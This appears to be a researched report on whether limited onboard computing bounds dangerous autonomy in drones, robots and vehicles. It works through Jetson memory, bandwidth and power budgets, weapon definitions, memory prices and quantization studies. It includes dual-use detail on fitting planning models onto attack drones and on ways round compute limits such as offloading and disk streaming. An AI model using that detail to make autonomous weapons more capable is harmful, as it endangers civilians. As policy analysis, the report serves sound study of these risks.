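# Limited onboard computing as a bound on dangerous autonomy in drones, robots and vehicles

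## Edge systems, their computers and the meaning of dangerous autonomy

An edge system is a machine, such as a drone, robot or vehicle, that does its computing on board instead of in a distant data centre. Its computer is often a small ready-made module such as Nvidia's Jetson, some versions of which are smaller than a bank card. The strongest AI models run on racks of far more powerful chips, so an edge system has a compute limit, which restricts the AI models it can run. This limit depends on the system's memory, processing speed, electrical power and memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the processor can read from memory.

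Whether a weak onboard computer keeps a machine from being dangerous when it acts alone depends a lot on what "dangerous" means. A machine needs surprisingly little computing to choose and attack a target without a further human decision, but far more to work out for itself how to pursue a broad goal in unfamiliar conditions. Some people treat the compute limit as a safety margin, reasoning that if the most capable models cannot fit on a drone, a drone that has lost contact with its operators cannot do the things that make those models worrying.

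### Why machines compute onboard

Developers train an AI model in a data centre on very large datasets. Running the finished model on new data, called inference, needs much less computing and can happen elsewhere. Developers can compress small, specialised models until they run on processors like the Jetson, according to *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

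*Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the standard reasons for running AI on a device's own computer, even though a data centre's is more powerful. Its data stop at December 2022, so its figures are dated, but the reasons have held up. One is delay, since a car that waited for a data centre to recognise a pedestrian would have to drive more slowly. Another is reliability. A surgical robot can malfunction when its network connection drops, and in war the loss of one computing hub disables the AI functions of every device that relies on it. An enemy can also intercept a radio link or use it to find the soldier at the other end. For civilians the similar concern is privacy, which is why Apple runs face recognition on the iPhone itself.

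Jamming is probably the main reason people want autonomy in weapons. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links and satellite positioning, as CSIS describes, and command posts that transmit heavily have drawn strikes. A drone that can finish its task without a link is therefore more useful there. These conditions also cut the drone off from any large computer.

Running a model on a small drone's own computer limits its performance. A data-centre chip can draw several hundred watts, which would drain the drone's battery quickly, and Miller and Lohn noted that a chip's packaging can raise its weight tenfold. They compared two versions of YOLOv7, a family of open-source programs that find and label objects in images. The largest version scored about 57% on a standard measure of detection accuracy but needed hardware that was too heavy and used too much power for a small drone. The smallest was 25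 times smaller, needed 60 times fewer calculations and could run on a low-power chip, but it scored 38.7%. Both scores overstated real-world performance, because other researchers found that performance fell by 40–45% on a benchmark closer to real-world imagery.

Larger machines had less onboard computing power than their size might suggest. Tesla designed its self-driving chip to use no more than 100 watts because safety rules and industry standards prevent such computers from running on the main battery. A captured Orlan-10, a medium-sized Russian reconnaissance drone, had a processor too weak to run most AI models.

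The YOLOv7 comparison measures error. A drone with the small detector still finds people and trucks, but it misses and mislabels more of them. Miller and Lohn thought this made such detectors unfit for automatic targeting, but warned that some users would tolerate the lower performance. The compute limit might therefore make a careless user's attacks more error-prone without reducing their number.

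### How engineers measure and shrink models

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 3.5 gigabytes, though the rounding can reduce its accuracy somewhat.

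Distillation is another way to make a small model, by training it to imitate a larger one. A developer might run a large detector over a million aerial photographs, then train a small detector to produce the same outputs.

Language models produce their output one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word or part of a long one, but in a robot it can stand for a small movement of a joint. A mixture-of-experts model stores many parameters but uses only some of them for each token. One that stores 30 billion and uses 3 billion per token does roughly as much calculation as a 3-billion-parameter model. This saves time and energy, but the model still needs enough memory for all 30 billion.

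A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Given a view of a kitchen and the words "put the cup in the sink", it produces commands for the robot's arm and gripper, step by step.

Offloading avoids the shrinking because the machine sends data over a link to a larger computer elsewhere, which does the work. A warehouse robot might send a photograph of a blocked aisle to a server and receive a new route, while its own computer keeps it from hitting anyone.

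### The layers of a drone's software

A drone runs several kinds of software that need very different amounts of computing power, so it is misleading to ask whether "the AI" fits on it. The figures here are rough.

Flight control is the lowest level of software. It reads the motion sensors hundreds or thousands of times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the aircraft stable. A cheap microcontroller with about a megabyte of working memory can run it.

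Recognition and tracking software finds objects in the camera image and follows them from frame to frame. The smallest YOLOv7 model has about 6 million parameters and does about 14 billion calculations per image. At 30 images a second, that is roughly 400 billion calculations a second, which a specialised chip drawing a few watts can do.

Navigation takes almost no computation while satellite positioning works. If the signal is jammed, a drone has to estimate its movement from its camera and motion sensors, or match the ground below against stored images. The kind of processor found in a phone can usually do this.

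Mission planning varies most in how much computing it needs. A list of waypoints, with a rule to turn back when the battery runs low, needs almost none. A language model that reads a situation and writes a plan needs far more. A 7-billion-parameter model does about 14 billion calculations for each token, close to what the small detector does for each image. But the language model has over a thousand times as many parameters to hold in memory and read, and a plan may be hundreds or thousands of tokens long. The compute limit constrains this top layer most, but a drone can attack something without that layer.

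### Two meanings of dangerous autonomy

Autonomous engagement, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target without a further human decision, is older than modern AI. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s. They include the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles by algorithm when there are too many for a human operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recounts that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters on its own from the early 1990s. The Harpy could detect a radar by its transmissions, which made recognition easier than it is for a drone hunting for tanks. The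 modern version Horowitz describes is still simple. A weapon flies to an area, runs an image classifier on one picture after another, and strikes when the classifier identifies a Russian tank.

Open-ended planning, also called agentic capability, means working out and revising the steps to a broad goal in unfamiliar conditions. To stop supplies reaching a town without human help, for example, a group of drones would have to do three things that no image classifier does: discover which roads matter, notice when the trucks changed route, and think of another approach when the first one failed.

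Existing definitions of autonomous weapons deal almost entirely with engagement, and they differ. The U.S. Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The directive excludes mines, and it classes many "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to encounter only the chosen target.

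The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a different definition. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, sensor readings that match a general target profile trigger the use of force. This includes mines, and the weapon need not use AI. Navigating autonomously or locking on to a target that someone has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous. A missile that switches on its seeker in flight and homes in on whatever radar it detects could therefore be semi-autonomous under the US definition but autonomous under the ICRC's.

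Neither definition sets a threshold of computing power. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition and that the US categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on the weapon's sophistication. Under the Red Cross definition, a pressure-triggered mine is an autonomous weapon even though it contains no computer, so no limit on computing power could rule out autonomous weapons in that sense.

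Just Security argues that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what its owners choose to allow. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Where the owners' choice is the only barrier, limited onboard computing provides no protection.

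Neither scheme clearly covers open-ended planning. The Red Cross definition excludes software that helps humans decide, and Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the new wording should treat the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a drone's onboard computer is only part of what needs measuring.

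### Two rival theses

The first thesis is that hardware limits capability. Small machines cannot carry the power supply or cooling that the best models need, and physical limits mean this will change slowly. Weapons need autonomy most where communication links fail, so a link to a data centre is no substitute for onboard computing. Horowitz made a version of this argument to Schneider, saying that a model that runs only in the cloud "almost by definition can't be used to power an autonomous weapon system". OpenAI has used similar reasoning to defend supplying the Pentagon only through the cloud.

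This argument is fairly strong as a practical point about jammed battlefields but weaker as a point about definitions. The American definition depends on whether an operator intervenes, so a weapon would still be autonomous if it received its targets over a working link from an unattended model in a data centre. Horowitz's own tank-hunting example also doesn't need a large model, in the cloud or elsewhere.

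The opposing view is that the cap is temporary or easy to get around. Distillation and quantization fit more ability into the same memory, low-power chips are improving, and where a link survives, even briefly, offloading lets a cheap machine use an expensive computer. A large model at headquarters can also plan the mission before launch, so that the drone needs only enough computing to carry it out. CSIS recommends a hybrid roughly like this, with central decision-making and some autonomy at the front for when communications fail.

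Miller and Lohn saw trends in both directions in 2023 and did not predict which would prevail. The best models were growing while researchers found ways to make models leaner, and specialised chips were improving while progress in general-purpose ones slowed. In their scheme, the gap between laboratory and field closes only if onboard hardware improves and models stop needing more computing power. Safety probably depends on whether drones have passed the level of capability at which a particular harm becomes possible, not on the size of this gap. Drones that stay a fixed distance behind a fast-moving frontier still become more capable every year.

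Ramos (2026) rejects the terms of the dispute. *We Shot the Wrong People* draws on his experience leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, where he authorised fire at the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that they lack the judgment needed in close ground combat and that more data or computing power will not supply it. If he is right, a better onboard computer would not make such a weapon safe to use among civilians. People might still use one with a poor computer.

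The evidence on these questions is uneven. Calculations from hardware specifications can show that a model will not fit or will run too slowly, but not that a model which fits is any good. Benchmark studies of shrunken models measure how much ability survives, usually on test questions far from a moving machine. Tests on real edge computers account for heat, power draw and delay, but cover only a few models and narrow tasks. Trials of remote links show what offloading can do while the link holds, and reveal little about jamming unless the testers jam it. A weapon recovered in Ukraine is good proof of what hardware someone chose to fit, though a circuit board seldom settles whether software or a person chose the target. Military programmes show what armed forces want and are willing to pay for, but their sponsors decide which results to publish. Driverless cars and civilian robots offer the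 longest records of machines working among people, although they carry bigger computers than a small drone can lift and do not operate under fire.

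## What memory, bandwidth and power allow: calculation from hardware specifications

Chip makers publish the memory, memory bandwidth and power draw of their modules. Anyone can use these figures to calculate the largest model a machine can hold, the maximum speed at which the model could produce tokens, and the most tokens it could produce on one battery charge. Real software falls short of these limits.

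The main example is the Jetson T5000, the larger of the two modules Nvidia sells in its Thor series of robot computers. It measures 10 by 8.7 centimetres. Nvidia lists it with 128 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s and a power draw that the user can set between 40 and 130 watts.

### Three ceilings

The memory ceiling depends on the size of the model:

memory needed (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + working memory

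At 4 bits each, the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 4 GB, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 35 GB. A mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters needs 60 GB to store them, even if it uses only 5 billion for each token. All three models fit in the T5000's memory, but a trillion-parameter model would need 500 GB and does not fit.

Working memory holds the operating system, the camera images and the language model's cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written. An 8-billion-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3 adds about 0.13 MB to its cache per token at 16-bit precision. After 32,000 tokens of orders, observations and earlier plans, the cache is slightly larger than the model. The 70-billion-parameter version needs about 10 GB to cache the same history.

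The speed ceiling comes from memory bandwidth. A processor can keep only some megabytes of data on the chip itself, so for every new token it has to read the parameters from memory again:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Dividing 273 GB/s by 4 GB gives at most 68 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter model. The limit for the 70-billion-parameter model is about 8, which is still faster than most people talk. The mixture-of-experts model is the largest of the three, but it reads only its 5 billion active parameters, or 2.5 GB, per token. Its limit is therefore the highest, at 109 tokens per second, as long as the machine has enough memory to hold the whole model.

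The processor's arithmetic speed hardly matters here. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter model. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series*, a technical brief from Nvidia (Pathak, 2025), puts the T5000 at 258 trillion 16-bit operations per second, enough for 16,000 tokens per second. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, reads about 3,350 GB/s, roughly twelve times the module's bandwidth, so Pathak is wrong to describe that bandwidth as "on par with modern data center accelerators".

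The processor also has to read the cache for each token, so a long history slows the model down. With 32,000 tokens in the cache, the 8-billion-parameter model drops from 68 tokens per second to about 33. The slowdown matters more for open-ended planning than for short commands, because a planner has to keep track of what it has seen and tried.

The energy ceiling is the number of tokens a machine can produce before it has to land or recharge:

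tokens per flight = tokens per second × seconds of flight

Running at full power, the T5000 uses 65 watt-hours in a half-hour flight. The 8-billion-parameter model can produce about 123,000 tokens in that time, the 70-billion-parameter model 14,000 and the mixture-of-experts model 197,000. If each decision takes 200 tokens of reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter model can make about 70 decisions per flight and the mixture-of-experts model nearly 1,000.

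Speculative decoding, a software technique, can raise this speed limit. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Pathak reports that this can triple output on Thor, or more, if the draft model's tokens match the large model's often enough. Tripling would take the 70-billion-parameter model from about 8 tokens per second to 23. The gain is probably smaller in unfamiliar situations, where a small model is more likely to predict the wrong tokens.

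One read of the parameters from memory can also serve several requests, so a robot could compare several plans at once, or one well-equipped vehicle could plan for a group of cheaper machines nearby. Each request would run at close to full speed until the caches grew large or arithmetic became the bottleneck. Counting one stream of tokens per machine therefore understates what a single good module could do for a group with working short-range links.

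### The same sums for a 16 GB module

A small drone is more likely to carry something like the Jetson Orin NX 16GB. Nvidia lists it with 102.4 GB/s of memory bandwidth and power settings from 10 to 40 watts. The 8-billion-parameter model fits easily in its memory and can produce up to 26 tokens per second.

The 70-billion-parameter model does not fit, because it would need 17.5 GB even at 2 bits per parameter, and rounding that far usually reduces accuracy considerably. If the cameras, the cache and the operating system take up 4 GB, the other 12 GB can hold a model of about 24 billion parameters at 4 bits, which could generate at most 8.5 tokens per second.

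The mixture-of-experts model doesn't fit either, which is arguably the bigger loss. Such models use more memory to reduce the bandwidth they need, so they suit a machine with plenty of memory and only moderate bandwidth. A 16 GB module has little of either. Even one with 30 billion parameters would fill 15 of the module's 16 GB.

Engineers can also get around the memory limit, but the model then runs much more slowly. The Orin NX accepts a solid-state drive over a connection that carries just under 8 GB/s. Software could keep 12 GB of the 70-billion-parameter model in memory and read the other 23 GB from the drive for every token. Each token would then take about three seconds, and a 200-token chain of reasoning about ten minutes. That is too slow for steering a drone, but a machine that didn't need the answer quickly could still use it.

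### Delay in metres

For a moving machine, these speeds are clearest as distances, so the table shows how far a drone flying at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels while a model produces 200 tokens, roughly a paragraph of reasoning.

| Model at 4 bits | Size | T5000: tokens/s | T5000: distance | Orin NX 16GB: tokens/s | Orin NX 16GB: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | 68 | 44 m | 26 | 117 m |
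| 70 billion parameters | 35 GB | 7.8 | 385 m | does not fit | – |
| Mixture of experts, 120 billion stored, 5 billion active | 60 GB | 109 | 27 m | does not fit | – |

A drone that flies 385 metres in the 26 seconds between decisions cannot use the 70-billion-parameter model to dodge a power line. Flight control and object detection handle that task, running as separate programs at much higher rates. The large model is still fast enough for decisions such as which road to search next.

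That delay is too long for a last-moment check on a target. Suppose a developer wanted a large model to look at the scene during the final approach and call off the attack if the people in view seemed to be civilians. Starting 385 metres out, the 70-billion-parameter model would have time for only one chain of reasoning, based mostly on an image taken from far away. The limit on processing speed would therefore weaken the safeguard without hindering the attack, because the small detector that guides the drone to the target runs fast enough.

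Memory determines which models a machine can run, and bandwidth determines how fast they run. A machine that can wait can use a larger, slower model. While a drone sits on a roof or a vehicle is parked beside a road, the 70-billion-parameter model on a T5000 can write 28,000 tokens in an hour, enough for a lot of planning. Low speed is therefore weak protection against open-ended planning when the machine can stop. Lack of memory is stronger protection, and so is lack of energy, at least for small aircraft.

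### What a drone and a car can power

Textbook physics gives the least power that a hovering drone needs:

hover power = √(weight³ ÷ (2 × air density × area swept by the propellers))

In theory, a 1-kilogram drone with four 24-centimetre propellers needs 46 watts to hover. Losses in the propellers and motors roughly double that, to about 90 watts. A T5000 running at its full 130 watts would draw more power than the drone needs to stay in the air.

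The computer's weight shortens flights further, because hover power rises faster than weight does. If a T5000 module, its heat sink and its supporting board added 300 grams, hovering would take about 137 watts and the whole drone would draw about 267. A 60 watt-hour battery that kept the bare drone up for 39 minutes would last only 13. An Orin NX running at 15 watts and adding 100 grams would leave about 30 minutes. These are estimates for an imagined drone, but they suggest that a small quadcopter can carry a 16 GB module with a tolerable loss of flight time, while a T5000 would shorten its flights too much to be practical.

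Larger drones can spare more power for computing. A 10-kilogram machine with four 70-centimetre propellers needs around 1,000 watts to hover, so a 130-watt computer shortens its flight by about an eighth, not counting the effect of the computer's weight. Nvidia likewise markets the 7.5-to-15-watt Jetson TX2 for "commercial drones" and the 10-to-30-watt Jetson AGX Xavier for "large industrial UAVs".

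Fixed-wing drones fly much more efficiently, so a computer that draws a lot of power shortens their flight time by a larger fraction. A 1-kilogram aircraft whose wings produce ten times as much lift as drag needs about 30 watts of electrical power to fly at 15 metres per second. Adding a 130-watt computer would cut its flight time to less than a fifth.

After a drone lands, its computer continues to drain the battery. With 60 watt-hours, the drone could run a T5000 at full power for 28 minutes and get about 13,000 tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model, but it would then have no energy left to fly. Lower power settings might considerably increase both the running time and the number of tokens. Pathak explains that these settings cap clock speeds and switch off cores. Since most of the arithmetic units are idle while a model produces tokens, a lower setting may reduce speed only slightly,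 provided the memory keeps its full bandwidth. At 40 watts and full bandwidth, the same battery would last 90 minutes and yield about 42,000 tokens.

Ground vehicles have far more energy available for computing than small drones do. An ordinary car's alternator supplies more than a kilowatt. A parked electric car with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery could run a T5000 at full power for 19 days, long enough for the 70-billion-parameter model to generate 13 million tokens. Drones, robots and vehicles therefore don't share a single compute limit, because the energy constraint is severe for a hand-launched drone but slight for a truck.

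### From the TX2 to Thor

Forecasts about onboard computers often start from Nvidia's advertised operations per second, which have grown much faster than memory bandwidth. The table below follows Nvidia's largest Jetson module through four generations, using Nvidia's own specifications because trade reports sometimes misprint them. The dates for the first three come from Nvidia's *Jetson TX2 System-on-Module* (2017), Nvidia (2018) on the AGX Xavier and Nvidia (2022) on the AGX Orin. Thor went on general sale in August 2025 (Nvidia, 2025).

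| Module | Year | Memory | Bandwidth | Advertised operations per second | Power | Bandwidth per watt at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TX2 | 2017 | 8 GB | 59.7 GB/s | 1.33 trillion | 7.5–15 W | 4.0 GB/s |
| AGX Xavier | 2018 | 16 GB | 137 GB/s | 32 trillion | 10–30 W | 4.6 GB/s |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 2022 | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 275 trillion | 15–60 W | 3.4 GB/s |
| Thor T5000 | 2025 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 2,070 trillion | 40–130 W | 2.1 GB/s |

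Between 2017 and 2025, advertised operations per second grew by a factor of more than 1,500. Memory grew by a factor of 16 and bandwidth by a factor of 4.6, so bandwidth doubled about every four years. Extrapolating from advertised operations per second would therefore overstate the speedup of onboard language models by a factor of hundreds.

Part of the growth in operations comes from a change in what Nvidia counts. The TX2's figure matches 16-bit arithmetic on its 256 cores, while the Orin's is for 8-bit arithmetic and Thor's is for 4-bit, and multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. The Orin and Thor figures also assume sparsity, meaning that developers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. A model without those zeros runs at half the advertised speed. On ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, Thor's 258 trillion operations are still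 about 190 times the TX2's figure.

At launch, Nvidia said Thor had 7.5 times the computing power of the Orin and 3.5 times its energy efficiency. Both ratios compare Thor's 4-bit performance with the Orin's 8-bit performance, and the efficiency ratio also adjusts for each chip's maximum power. If both chips do 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the same calculation gives Thor about 3.8 times the speed and 1.7 times the efficiency.

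Efficiency at full power has fallen for producing tokens one at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model can produce at most 15 tokens per second on a TX2, at about 1 joule per token. On a T5000 the limit is more than four times as high, but each token takes 1.9 joules. This measure is crude because the T5000's 130 watts include power for arithmetic units that the task barely uses. Speculative decoding uses some of those units, and a lower power setting switches some of them off. Even so, the table does not support the idea that each new generation will let a small drone run a much larger language model on the same battery.

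Image recognition has gained far more. It reuses each parameter many times across a picture, so it depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. Nvidia ran three image networks on the Xavier and the TX2, both set to 15 watts, and measured power with sensors on the modules. The Xavier processed five to more than seven times as many images per joule as the TX2. Nvidia expected software improvements to raise this to ten times, and it claims "10x the energy efficiency" for the Xavier without qualification in its current list of Jetson modules.

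Faster arithmetic has also helped language models that process images. A camera image might become 1,000 tokens, which the model can read in parallel. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 trillion operations to do this, which take at least 12 seconds on a TX2 and 0.06 seconds on a T5000. New onboard computers can therefore process a scene almost immediately, but their ability to reason about it at length has improved much less.

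Even the oldest module in the table, the TX2, which Nvidia sold for $399 in 2017, had enough computing power to find a truck and follow it, as autonomous engagement requires. In Nvidia's demonstrations, the TX2 could detect and track objects in two high-definition video streams at once, and the Xavier could handle 30. The small YOLOv7 detector needs roughly 400 billion calculations a second for live video, about a third of the TX2's rated capacity, and its parameters take up only a few megabytes. The greater computing power of later modules allowed better accuracy and more cameras.

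The advertised figures can also change while the hardware stays the same. A preliminary Nvidia datasheet listed the Orin NX 16GB at 100 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia now advertises 157 trillion. For the smaller Orin Nano 8GB, an Nvidia product list with the older figures shows 40 trillion at a maximum of 15 watts, while Nvidia's current specifications show 67 trillion at a maximum of 25 watts. Nvidia achieved the increase partly by letting the modules draw more power. A rule that limits advertised operations per second would therefore have to specify the number format, sparsity and power setting, or a module could exceed the limit after it was sold.

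### The memory shortage of 2026

Until 2026, each generation of Jetson modules had more memory than the last, and buyers could expect the maximum to keep rising. Then data centres began to buy up much of the world's supply of DRAM, the type of chip that holds a running model. Manufacturers have moved production towards the faster memory that data-centre processors use, which leaves less for everything else. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

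DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average DRAM price was about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of every Jetson product listed in Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. For orders of at least a thousand units, the T5000 went from $2,999 to $4,999 and the Orin NX 16GB from $599 to $999. The 32 GB version of the AGX Orin doubled to $1,799. The increases ranged from 33% to 101%, with the largest on the old Jetson Nano, which went from $99 to $199.

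Nvidia gave no reason for the price increases, but memory is very likely the main one. The modules with the most memory generally rose the most in dollars, and a week earlier Nvidia had advertised a new module partly as a way to "reduce costs amid high memory prices". Its large customers also face increases, though apparently proportionally smaller ones. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that servers with Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027.

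The shortage is also ending sales of older modules. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* reports that Nvidia is retiring several TX2 and Xavier modules early because they use an older kind of memory that has become scarce and expensive. Connect Tech, a Canadian maker of boards for Jetson modules, took its last orders for them in July 2026 and will ship the last units a year later.

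Nvidia is responding to high memory prices with two smaller Thor modules, the T3000 and T2000, due in the first quarter of 2027. The T3000 has 32 GB of memory, a quarter of the T5000's, but keeps the full 273 GB/s of bandwidth at about half the power. Nvidia claims that it runs language and robot models about as fast as the T5000. This is plausible given the speed ceiling set by memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* likewise explains that equal bandwidth should mean similar speed when bandwidth is the bottleneck.

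The claim can hold only for models that fit in memory. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 35 GB, which is slightly too much, and the 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model needs far more than is available. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the T3000 is the better choice for a drone because it generates the same 68 tokens per second with roughly half the energy per token.

The T2000 has 16 GB of memory and, according to ServeTheHome, 137 GB/s of bandwidth, half that of the T5000. Callaghan, Connect Tech's chief product officer, lists it at 40 watts. It could run the 8-billion-parameter model at up to 34 tokens per second, a third faster than the Orin NX 16GB at the same maximum power. Nvidia intends it for simpler jobs, such as smart cameras and warehouse robots.

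If robot makers choose these modules over the T5000, the typical robot of 2027 will have less memory than Nvidia's best module offered in 2025. That would tighten the compute limit almost entirely for large planning models. Detectors that take up a few megabytes would run as before. The builder of a cheap attack drone may hesitate to add a $999 module to an airframe worth a few hundred dollars, but won't need one to recognise vehicles.

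High prices also give engineers a reason to waste less memory. Nvidia reports that the humanoid robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots, along with Connect Tech, cut their software's memory use by as much as 15 GB, enough to move from the 64 GB Orin to the 32 GB one. SandStar, which makes AI systems for shops, saved up to 4 GB and moved from a 16 GB module to an 8 GB one. Developers are making models smaller as well. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Edge, a model for robots, has only 4 billion parameters. When memory becomes cheap again, the same software will still use less of it, leaving more room on each module for other uses.

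Forecasts of when that will happen shifted during the autumn. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three more quarters. In mid-November, TrendForce predicted that prices would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 and by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). By the end of the month, it expected contract prices to start falling in early 2028 (すまほん!!, *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？*, 2026). Any protection from expensive memory may therefore last only a year or two, less than the working life of most vehicles and many military drones.

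## How far models can be shrunk: benchmark studies of distillation and quantization

A 16 GB module can hold a language model of roughly 24 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Developers can fit more ability into the same memory by quantizing a larger model, distilling a larger model into a smaller one, or training better small models. Researchers have measured the effects of all three, mostly on text.

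### Storing parameters with fewer bits

Developers usually quantize a model after training it. The software splits the parameters into groups, often of 128, and finds the smallest and largest value in each group. Four bits can label 16 levels, so the software spaces 16 levels evenly over that range and replaces each parameter with the label of the nearest one. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart and a parameter of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Two bits allow only four levels, 0.25 apart, so the same parameter becomes 0.20. Each bit removed roughly quadruples the average squared error.

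Some methods improve on plain rounding by first running sample text through the model. As GPTQ rounds the parameters, it adjusts those still unrounded to offset the errors. AWQ finds the parameters that affect the output most and rescales them so that they lose less precision. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found this approach promising, but retraining a large model is expensive.

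One study tested a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on six sets of maths, science, coding and logic problems. At 16 bits per parameter, the model averaged 72.5%. At 4 bits, it averaged 71.6% with the quantization method GPTQ and 73.2% with another, AWQ, but only 61.2% with plain rounding. At 3 bits, it fell to 67.1% with GPTQ and 45.7% with AWQ. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model lost almost nothing at 3 bits with GPTQ and about six points with AWQ. No set had more than 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

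Quantized models also tended to write longer chains of reasoning before answering. With GPTQ, the 3-bit version of the 4-billion-parameter model wrote 49% more tokens than the original, and with AWQ it wrote 276% more. On an edge system, going from 4 bits to 3 lets the processor produce tokens up to a third faster, but with GPTQ the longer reasoning cancels the gain. With AWQ, the 3-bit model would take about 2.6 times as long to answer as the 4-bit one.

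### What rounding does to agents

Agents quantized to 4 bits finish about as many tasks as their originals, even though each step an agent takes depends on the result of the last, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten combinations of model and task area in simulated customer service and found no significant change in the final score in any of them.

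Google's Gemma-4-31B, acting as an agent for a phone company, tried to use tools it did not have in 19.5% of its commands at 16-bit precision and 38.3% at 4-bit. Its final score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the test allows ten failed commands per task and the model usually had room to recover. When the researchers recalculated the scores with only two failures allowed, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

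A drone that hits a power line or attacks the wrong vehicle cannot try again, so the stricter allowance probably suits physical machines better. The damage was this large in only one of the ten combinations. Qwen-3.6-27B hardly ever called a missing tool at 16 bits, and quantization did not noticeably change that. A prompt reminding Gemma of its available tools after each failure cut its invalid calls from 1,646 to 82 without extra hardware.

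Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found no significant loss of accuracy in four 4-bit coding agents. The agents had solved only 5–14% of the problems at 16 bits, so their accuracy had little room to fall. How they solved the problems sometimes changed a lot. At 16 bits, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 by running and revising it. After AWQ quantization, it solved none without testing and 25 by running and revising. Coding agents can work this way because code is easy to run and discard, but a drone can rehearse a flight only if it has a good simulation.

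Other evidence is less favourable to 4-bit agents. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1–3% on tool use and workflow generation but by 10–15% on real-world application tasks. Small experiments can also favour either version. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on recovery from temporary tool failures. Depending on the prompt, results ranged from a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit version to a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit one.

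### Below 4 bits

Two studies from autumn 2026 differ on how far below 4 bits an agent's model can be quantized. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on 67 tasks with Polish prompts and a simulated weather service. Going from 3 bits to 2 cut the share of tasks completed from 71.6% to 4.5% for the largest model, and from 46.3% to 14.9% and from 22.4% to 1.5% for the other two.

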